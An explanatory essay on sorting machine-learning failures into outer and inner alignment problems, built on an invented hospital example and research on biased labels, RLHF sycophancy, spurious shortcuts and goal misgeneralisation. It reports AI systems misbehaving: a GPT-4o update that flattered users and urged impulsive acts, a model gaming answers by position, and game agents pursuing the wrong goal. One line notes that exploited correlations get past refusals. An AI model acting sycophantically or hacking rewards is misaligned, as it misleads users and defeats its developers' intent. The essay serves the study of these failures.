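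The hospital could correct for the errors if it knew how they arose. If staff knew that 40 per cent of the district's high-need patients had the wrong label, they could divide 42 per cent by 0.6 to recover the true figure of 70 per cent. The spending labels would then be poor but usable evidence of need. Without such knowledge, the correct rule is usually impossible to identify. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) finds an exception only for two equally common classes. The hospital's patients are split equally, but the exception does not apply to them because it assumes that the error rate depends only on a patient's true label, and here it also depends on where the patient lives.

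### A deployed algorithm that predicted cost

Real health systems have used cost in place of need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra-care programmes. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the algorithm's objective, along with its inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients treated at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

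The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

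The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs well. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of predicted risk, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Because of this gap, an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' need.

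The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and tested them on patients outside the training set. When the label was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black. That share was 21.0 per cent for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent for active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, but its highest-risk group accounted for 14.8 per cent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5 per cent for the total cost model.

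The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same sample, inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

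This is unusually good evidence that the labels caused most of the failure, because nothing else changed. The bias appeared in a sample of millions, so more data would not have been enough. But whether cost was the wrong target depends partly on what the designers wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, because the programme existed partly to reduce costs. A manufacturer that wanted only to find expensive patients could say that its objective was right and that health systems used the scores for another purpose.

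### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

Labels that measure health instead of cost may still not record what doctors want to know. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a system that a team at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The team used deaths as labels, and its neural network predicted them well. But a second program, trained on the same data to generate readable rules, produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

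The rule was true of the patients in the data. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, which helped more of them survive. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have denied new asthma patients the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care. The labels recorded who died under the care they actually received, and nobody had reason to think those records were wrong. Tal calls the mismatch between these labels and the doctors' question target specification bias. He distinguishes it from errors in recording data, such as a clerk entering a positive test as negative, and from label bias, such as a test that misses a disease. In both of those cases, a label misrepresents what happened. Target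 specification bias remains even if every label is accurate, because the intended target is what would have happened under different conditions.

The mismatch in the cost algorithm is more obvious, because cost and illness are different things. Tal reserves the term "proxy bias" for such cases and notes that a better label can fix them. Target specification bias is harder to remove, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under different care. More data from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the doctors would keep sending asthma patients to intensive care.

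The invented hospital could have this problem if it replaced spending with a record of who needed emergency treatment the following year. Patients who already had extra care would need emergency treatment less often, so a model might treat signs of good care as signs of low need. The staff would have to estimate how many emergencies the care had prevented. Tal compares this with calibrating atomic clocks. The second is defined by an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce, so physicists estimate how far each clock departs from that ideal.

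### Ratings that reward agreement

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they use people's ratings as feedback, because a rating may accurately record what someone liked without showing whether the answer was good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The updated model was more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

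The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the users' ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

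OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial could not easily expose a fault in users' preferences, because it also measured those preferences.

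OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the failure did not come from a lack of clear intentions. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it reported no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. Its account supports the claim that user ratings contributed to the failure but does not measure how much.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how a preference among raters could become a habit in a model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people choosing between pairs of answers. A reward model then learns a score r for each answer, in the most common method by assuming that

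probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and in 60 per cent of comparisons raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the belief. To match this rate, the reward model must score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the paper's idealised account of the next stage, training multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, a model that originally agreed 30 per cent of the time would agree 39 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 5. Raters who only mildly prefer agreement could therefore produce a model that agrees far more often than they favoured it.

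A majority preference for agreement does not always have this effect. The average score depends on the strength of each preference, so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak ones for agreement. If agreement wins 60 per cent of the time in nine kinds of comparison but only 1 per cent of the time in a tenth kind, the average score slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

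They also had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model gave higher rewards to agreement, and less common on the others. The same reward model can therefore be a bad target for one prompt and a good target for another.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites support for part of this claim from an earlier analysis of human preference data, in which people were more likely to choose answers that matched a user's views. But Shapira and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which excludes most reward-modelling failures. Their experiment measured the scores of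 real reward models, and those scores could reflect biased ratings, poor generalisation from good ratings, or both.

The authors also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. Developers could test this conjecture by asking both the users who wrote the questions and independent raters to judge the same pairs of answers.

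### When the reward model makes the mistake

Training with a reward model has two stages, so the same mistake can be inner at one stage and outer at the next. Suppose the hospital's doctors correctly rate 1,000 care plans, and the good plans happen to be long. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score plans by length. The hospital then uses the scores to train a second model to write care plans, and this model learns to add unnecessary text.

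The reward model received correct feedback and generalised badly, which makes its failure inner in the broad sense. The plan-writing model received high rewards for padded plans, so its failure is outer. It may have learned exactly what its training objective favoured. Someone who treats the two models as one system could call the whole failure inner, because every human rating was correct.

If the doctors' ratings were themselves biased toward long plans, the reward model could reproduce them accurately, and the failure would be outer at both stages. The padded plans would look the same as when the ratings are correct. With correct ratings, the hospital should show the doctors more long, bad plans and retrain the reward model on their ratings, but if the ratings are biased, it should first change the instructions or choose different raters.

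An investigator can distinguish the two by asking both the original raters and a group of careful raters to rate the plans that the reward model scores highest. If the careful raters reject the plans but the original raters approve of them, the original ratings are probably at fault. If both groups reject them, the reward model has generalised badly. Running the same test on the answers that agreed with the user in Shapira and colleagues' experiment would help show how much of the sycophancy came from people's preferences.

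The second model also makes the reward model's mistakes matter more. It may learn to write the few strange plans that the reward model overrates, a problem Turner also raised about graders. Developers can collect new ratings as the second model's behaviour changes, but these may come too late if an agent can work out in advance which action the reward model would overrate.

### What the errors imply for each rule

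Hubinger's test, which assumes infinite data, handles random errors best. It treats a model that memorises 100 random flips as a problem of limited data, and it correctly predicts that the cost algorithm's bias would persist in a larger sample. But its result for the spending labels depends on whether the records identify the patients with wrong labels and whether the billing office counts as part of the objective. For the care plans, someone must also decide whether the objective is the doctors' judgement, which passes the test, or the reward model's score, which fails.

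Wentworth's original definition counts the training data as part of the target, so a model that reproduces all 100 random flips is optimal and its failure is an outer one. The definition therefore puts errors that more data would correct in the same category as errors that more data would reinforce. It works better for the pneumonia system. Good performance on the death records was a poor guide to good admission decisions, so the failure is outer even though no record was false.

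Under the feedback rule, an investigator examines the labels, where Obermeyer and colleagues found the main problem. But counting wrong labels would not distinguish the random flips from the spending labels. An investigator who checked the pneumonia labels against death certificates would find no errors and call the failure inner. To call it outer, the investigator would have to compare the labels with the outcomes patients would have had under equal care, which nobody observed.

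Ngo's main-cause test has the most direct support, because changing the cost algorithm's label was close to the experiment that the test requires. The change removed 84 per cent of the measured bias, which makes the failure mainly an outer alignment problem. The test is harder to apply to the pneumonia case, because preventing that failure through the labels would have meant recording some surviving patients with asthma as deaths. Those records would be false, but they would better reflect the risk that the doctors wanted to predict.

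## Whether spurious features are rewarded by the data or preferred by the learner

A model can learn the wrong rule from correct labels, as in the hospital's scanner case. It may use a spurious feature like the scanner mark because the most accurate rule on the training data relies on it. Or a rule without the feature may do at least as well on that data, and the learner's inductive bias leads it to the feature anyway. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem both to skewed data and to the inductive biases of learning algorithms. Most rules for sorting failures into outer and inner alignment problems don't distinguish between these two causes, though the fixes can differ.

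### When the mark predicts better than the sign

So far, the scanner mark has matched the label for all or nearly all of the 1,000 patients. Suppose instead that it matches the correct label for 95 per cent of them, and that each record also contains a medical sign that matches the label for 90 per cent. Among patients with the same label, whether the sign matches is independent of whether the mark does.

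The sign and the mark then agree for 860 of the 1,000 patients and disagree for 140. Among those 140, the mark is right for 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 95 patients and the sign for 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 45. The most accurate rule therefore follows the mark when the two disagree, and since they agree for all other patients, it always follows the mark.

A rule that follows the scanner's mark is wrong for 5 per cent of patients in training, but for 50 per cent at a hospital whose scanner prints the mark at random. A rule that follows the sign alone is wrong for 10 per cent in both places. The training data therefore reward following the mark, even though the staff would prefer a rule that follows the sign.

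More records from the same scanner would only confirm that the mark is the better predictor. Enough records from hospitals where the mark is random would help. If they make up a share w of the data, the mark matches the label in a fraction 0.95 − 0.45w of cases, which falls below the sign's 0.90 once w exceeds one ninth.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call it a structural failure when relying on a spurious feature improves a model's performance on data like its training data. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the best rule for those photographs would use the ink. In practice, the model would help make the diagnosis, so the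 ink might not be there yet. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on such data.

### When the sign is always right

Now suppose the sign matches the label for every patient, while the mark still matches it for 95 per cent. Given the sign, the mark adds no information about the label. A learner that still relies on the mark does so because of its inductive bias.

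*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen even in a very simple model. The researchers gave each of 1,000 training cases a label of +1 or −1 and 300 inputs. One input, the stable feature, always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label in 90 per cent of cases, and the researchers multiplied it by 10. The other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, then tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10 per cent of cases.

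The model classified every training case correctly but fewer than 40 per cent of the test cases, even though the stable feature alone would have given a perfect score on both sets. It was right about 90 per cent of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent of the time when it didn't. More training did not help, and the training loss was already around one billionth, so the algorithm had not stalled.

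The explanation lies in how the usual loss treats confidence. If the model's score for a case is s and the label is y, the margin is m = ys, which is positive when the model is right and larger when it is more confident. The loss is

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss keeps falling as m grows, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the margins. For a linear model that can fit every case, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training case a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut is 10 times as large as the stable feature, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on the stable feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer in about 100 training cases, but the model can correct these by putting small weights on noise that happens to distinguish them. Puli and colleagues prove that when the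 shortcut is large enough and has few enough exceptions, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature.

The researchers built the shortcut's advantage into the experiment to reflect evidence that networks tend to learn shortcuts first. Their result shows that inductive bias can be enough to produce the failure, but not how often it is the cause. It also rules out the common explanation that models learn shortcuts only when they have more parameters than training cases, because this model had 300 weights and 1,000 training cases.

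### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known test of spurious features in images. The dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the 4,795 training images show a bird on its usual background, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

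A standard image network, ResNet-50, learned to classify every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy averaged 97.3 per cent but was only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The bird determines the label, so the background did not help a model that could recognise the bird. The network had apparently memorised the rare training images without learning a rule that worked on similar ones.

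When the researchers added a strong penalty for large weights, the network could no longer fit every image, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7 per cent in training and 21.3 per cent in the test. That group had only 56 of the 4,795 training images, so errors on it added little to the average loss. With the same penalty, training to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average gave 84.6 per cent test accuracy on that group. So whether training rewards a shortcut can depend on the model and the penalty as well as the data. Someone who counts the penalty as part of the training objective could reasonably call the 21.3 per cent an outer failure and the original 60.0 per cent an inner one.

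Larger models can make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave rare groups more weight in the loss and varied model size. On Waterbirds, a small model that used 90 features had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, while models large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4 per cent. They suggest that these larger models are biased towards solutions that require less memorising. A model that uses the background has to memorise only the few images where the background doesn't match the bird, while a model that uses the bird itself may have to memorise more because the bird's features are less clear-cut.

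These experiments used networks that are now old and small, and later work revised the account of what they had learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on a similar version of Waterbirds and measured 73.8 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised this to 93.7 per cent. For a network that had seen no exceptions in training, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4 to 94 per cent. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in their final decision. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which background and bird were unrelated, greatly reduced the problem.

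Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, however, tried that repair on medical images and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious features. Success on Waterbirds is also a poor guide to success on other benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

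*SpurLens* (2025) reports that newer models that take both images and text still do worse on Waterbirds when the background is misleading, even though they were not trained on that dataset. The paper attributes the gaps to spurious correlations left over from earlier training, but warns that the dataset's artificial images may also confuse the models.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

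Developers normally test a model on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on this test but behave differently elsewhere. They looked for such differences by training the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting parameters.

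Fifty copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

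In a medical example closer to the hospital's problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera type than on the standard test. Two copies had confidence scores that were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

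These differences are evidence about the cause of a failure. If the data reward a shortcut, every well-trained copy should learn it and show the same defect. When the copies behave differently, the data did not determine which rule they learned. The hospital could therefore train ten models with different seeds and test them on patients for whom the mark and the sign disagree.

Agreement between the copies would be much weaker evidence, because learners can share a bias. Puli and colleagues' linear model approaches the same max-margin solution from any starting point, so all its copies would depend on the shortcut even though the data didn't reward it. If the copies agreed, the staff would have to compare the best rule that uses the mark with the best rule that ignores it, on held-out patients from the same scanner. If the rule that uses the mark is more accurate, the data reward it.

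### How a strong correlation slows the right rule

The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the data affect how strongly a learner prefers a shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature, the one that should decide the label:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

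Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α reflects how often the spurious feature goes with the label. If the spurious feature is 1.2 times as strong as the core one, the condition holds at α = 0.95 (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) but not at α = 0.75 (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). The learner has the same tendency in both cases, but it only takes effect when the correlation is stronger.

Learning a shortcut early can also prevent a network from learning the right rule later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network trained on a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label.

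The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. It soon classifies most cases confidently, which leaves little loss to drive further learning, so the right rule stays weak. When exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network gets almost all of them wrong, even with enough data to learn the right rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share is fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the right rule but keeps the shortcut alongside it. A hospital that stopped training early could then see a failure that longer training would have reduced.

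### Planted shortcuts in language models

Researchers have also planted spurious features in the data for post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a language model to follow instructions. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on such data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in each pair, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked good or bad.

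The researchers made nine data sets, covering school arithmetic, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a maximum sentence length. In some, the good answers contained an irrelevant extra, such as a date, that the bad answers lacked. In others, the good answers came from a narrow range, such as sums whose answer was always between 1 and 5. The planted pattern affected either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. The researchers trained 162 models, using three sizes of Llama from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on broader sets of questions.

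The table shows the average accuracy of the three model sizes, in per cent, when 10 and then 90 per cent of the examples contain the pattern.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: certain words in good answers | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: results only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: certain words in good answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
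| Documents: a date in good answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answer always late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: good answer always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the other two instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so those results reveal little about the planted patterns.

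Extra words and dates hardly affected accuracy, but a model could still have learned to add dates everywhere, because an answer with an unnecessary date can be correct. Accuracy fell most when the good answer was always "no answer", especially with SFT, which trains the model to copy the good answers directly. If the passages really lacked the answers, a model that used them correctly could have matched every example, and the failure came from how the model generalised. If the passages contained the answers, the data rewarded a wrong response. Shuieh and colleagues class the pattern as a narrow range of examples, which fits the first explanation better, but the accuracy figures are compatible with both.

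The study has no models trained on clean data, so it can't show how much harm the first 10 per cent did. The comparison between methods is also uncertain, because SFT used a learning rate four times KTO's and almost seven times DPO's. KTO and DPO may have looked more robust partly because they changed the models less. Shuieh and colleagues reasonably conclude that no method was best for every task.

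Outside such controlled experiments, researchers often can't inspect the training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject matter, and that people can exploit this to get past a model's refusals. The paper describes its GPT-4o results as speculative because the researchers couldn't confirm that GPT-4o's training data contained these correlations.

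### What a successful repair implies

Reweighting the hospital's records is a good fix when the mark predicts better than the sign. The mark is wrong for 50 patients and right for 950, so counting each of the 50 patients 19 times in the loss would make the mark right half the time by weight. The best rule would then follow the sign. The labels were correct, but the unweighted average over the records rewarded the wrong rule.

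If the sign is always right, reweighting does not change the best rule, because following the sign gives no errors under any weights. Reweighting can still help a model that can't fit every training example. In the 2019 Waterbirds experiments, tuned models reached 88.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group with reweighting and 63.7 per cent without. For the large models in the 2020 experiments, which could fit every image, reweighting did not remove the problem. Discarding most of the common images worked much better, because it reduced the advantage of memorising only the exceptions. Puli and colleagues add that reweighting does not change the max-margin solution, whereas discarding cases can, though it risks overfitting the smaller data set.

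New data can help with either failure, so an improvement after adding it doesn't show which one occurred. If the mark was the better predictor in the original data, adding records from other scanners can make the sign the better one. If the sign already predicted perfectly, the new records increase the training loss from relying on the mark. Something similar holds for preference data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects pairs of equally good answers to add to DPO training, because such pairs can teach a model to disregard a spurious difference between answers.

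A failure that can be repaired by changing the loss is not necessarily an outer one. Puli and colleagues replaced the usual loss with several that penalise margins above a threshold. A model that uses only the stable feature can give every case the same margin, whereas one that relies on the shortcut is more confident where the shortcut agrees with the label. On Waterbirds, the new losses raised accuracy on the worst group from 70.8 per cent to between 75.9 and 80.5 per cent, averaged over two runs. This improvement does not show that the old loss was a bad objective, because with unlimited data the old loss also favours the rule that uses only the bird. The new losses helped by changing which solution the learner found among those that fit the training images. They are not guaranteed to help when the shortcut predicts the label better than the stable feature does, because then no rule based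 on the stable feature fits every case.

Some repairs change neither the data nor the loss. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, removed the smaller components of the changes that fine-tuning had made to language models' parameters. On a data set of online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by a spurious feature by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Such a repair shows that the model had also learned something useful, but reveals little about why it learned the shortcut.

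The feedback rule classifies the scanner failure as inner whether the sign is right for 90 per cent of patients or for all of them. It would lead the hospital to look for a better learner even when the best possible learner would follow the mark. Wentworth's split between optimal and non-optimal policies separates these two cases if the staff judge the model on new patients from the same scanner. On the original 1,000 records, a model that memorised the 50 exceptions would look optimal too.

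When the sign is imperfect, the result of Hubinger's test depends on the mix of patients we choose. The objective passes if hospitals with a random mark supply more than a ninth of the imagined infinite data, and otherwise it fails. Ngo's main-cause test has a different difficulty. Among the 140 patients for whom the sign and the mark disagree, the staff could make the sign the better predictor by changing 26 of the 95 labels that match the mark, half in each direction. Such a small change to the feedback suggests an outer failure, but all 26 new labels would be false.

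## Distribution shift and whether the target covers cases missing from training

Relying on the scanner mark does little harm until the model is used on patients for whom the mark no longer predicts the medical sign. This change is an example of distribution shift. After a larger shift, the training objective may have no definite value for the new cases. Nobody can then tell whether the model failed to follow the objective or the objective failed to capture what the designers wanted.

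### What can change at the children's hospital

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define a distribution shift as any difference in how often inputs x and labels y occur together:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

This can happen when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 training patients are children, every record gives the patient's age, and all the labels are right. A rule that is right about every adult and wrong about every child has a loss of 0.02 in training but 1 at the children's hospital.

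Liu and colleagues describe a standard remedy, importance reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each training case by the frequency of such cases in use divided by their frequency in training. Children make up 2 per cent of the training patients and all of the new ones, so each child's record gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and each adult's a weight of 0. The bad rule's weighted loss is then (20 × 50)/1000 = 1, the same as in use. The staff need to know in advance that the new patients will be children, and the model still has only 20 relevant records to learn from. Reweighting cannot help if the training data contain no children.

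The frequency of outcomes can also change, which Liu and colleagues call label shift. Suppose that among both adults and children, a medical sign appears in 80 per cent of patients in high need and 20 per cent of the others. Half of the training patients are in high need, so 80 per cent of the training patients with the sign are in high need. If only 10 per cent of the children are in high need, then out of every 100 children, the sign appears in 8 who are in high need and 18 who are not. Selecting everyone with the sign was the best rule in training, but 18 of every 26 children it selects don't need extra care.

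Finally, the correct answer for the same input can change. A resting pulse of 130 is a danger sign in an adult but can be normal in a baby. If the records leave out age, a model trained on correctly labeled adult records can learn a rule that is wrong for babies. Recording age would make this a change in the mix of inputs instead, because babies' records would then differ from adults'. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what the hospital records.

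Under the feedback rule, all these failures are inner because every label was correct for its patient. Under definitions that compare behaviour with the training objective, they are also inner, but only if the objective has a definite value for children.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the objective does have a definite value in new cases. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned points. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the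 end of the level.

Because the reward is a program, anyone can run it on a level with the coin in the middle. It gives 10 points for the coin and none for reaching the wall, so the agent scores poorly on the objective it was trained on. This makes it an inner alignment failure in the broad sense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise counts the goal as correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The narrow sense may not apply, since Langosco and colleagues did not show that their agents were mesa-optimisers.

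The training levels varied widely in layout, which helped the agents learn to move well but did not teach them what to move towards. When the researchers placed the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and randomising its position in more levels reduced the misses further.

The exact goal the agents had learned is less clear. Each agent combined a policy with a critic that estimated future reward. The researchers made the end wall permeable and observed 114 cases in which an agent reached it. The policy continued through the wall every time, although the critic's estimates were highest just before it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to assign high value to being at the wall. Either way, the failure is still inner, because neither moving right nor being at the wall earns points when the coin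 is elsewhere.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models. The correct answer in its biased training set is always option A, and the model learns to choose answers by position. As in CoinRun, the labels are correct, and the objective is well defined on new questions because an answer key covers them.

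### When even a program leaves the answer open

A programmed reward does not always define the target in cases missing from training. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. A program that rewards yellow things and one that rewards lines give the same points on every training maze, so the training rewards don't show which was meant.

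Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then went through a second stage of training, usually with a different object as the goal. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

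Although training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as a reward model scores answers. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features the second stage did not reward.

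Suppose an agent trained to reach red crosses is placed in a new situation, where it consistently prefers a black cross to a red diamond. Its reward function never treated either object as the goal, so calling this preference a failure requires specifying which object the designers wanted it to prefer. The agent's consistency is evidence that it has learned something like a goal, but not that the goal is wrong.

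### Monsters, bad guides and a shoplifter

Shah and colleagues (2022) describe several failures in which the reward in the new case is clear. One occurs in a grid game where an agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. Shields earn no points, but an agent that carries one destroys the next monster it meets. The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is sensible.

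These agents then played for 200 steps. They often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The agents caused the distribution shift themselves by destroying the monsters, since the rules and starting position had not changed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

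In another example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that did so. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. But it had learned to follow its partner, and the penalties no longer changed its parameters.

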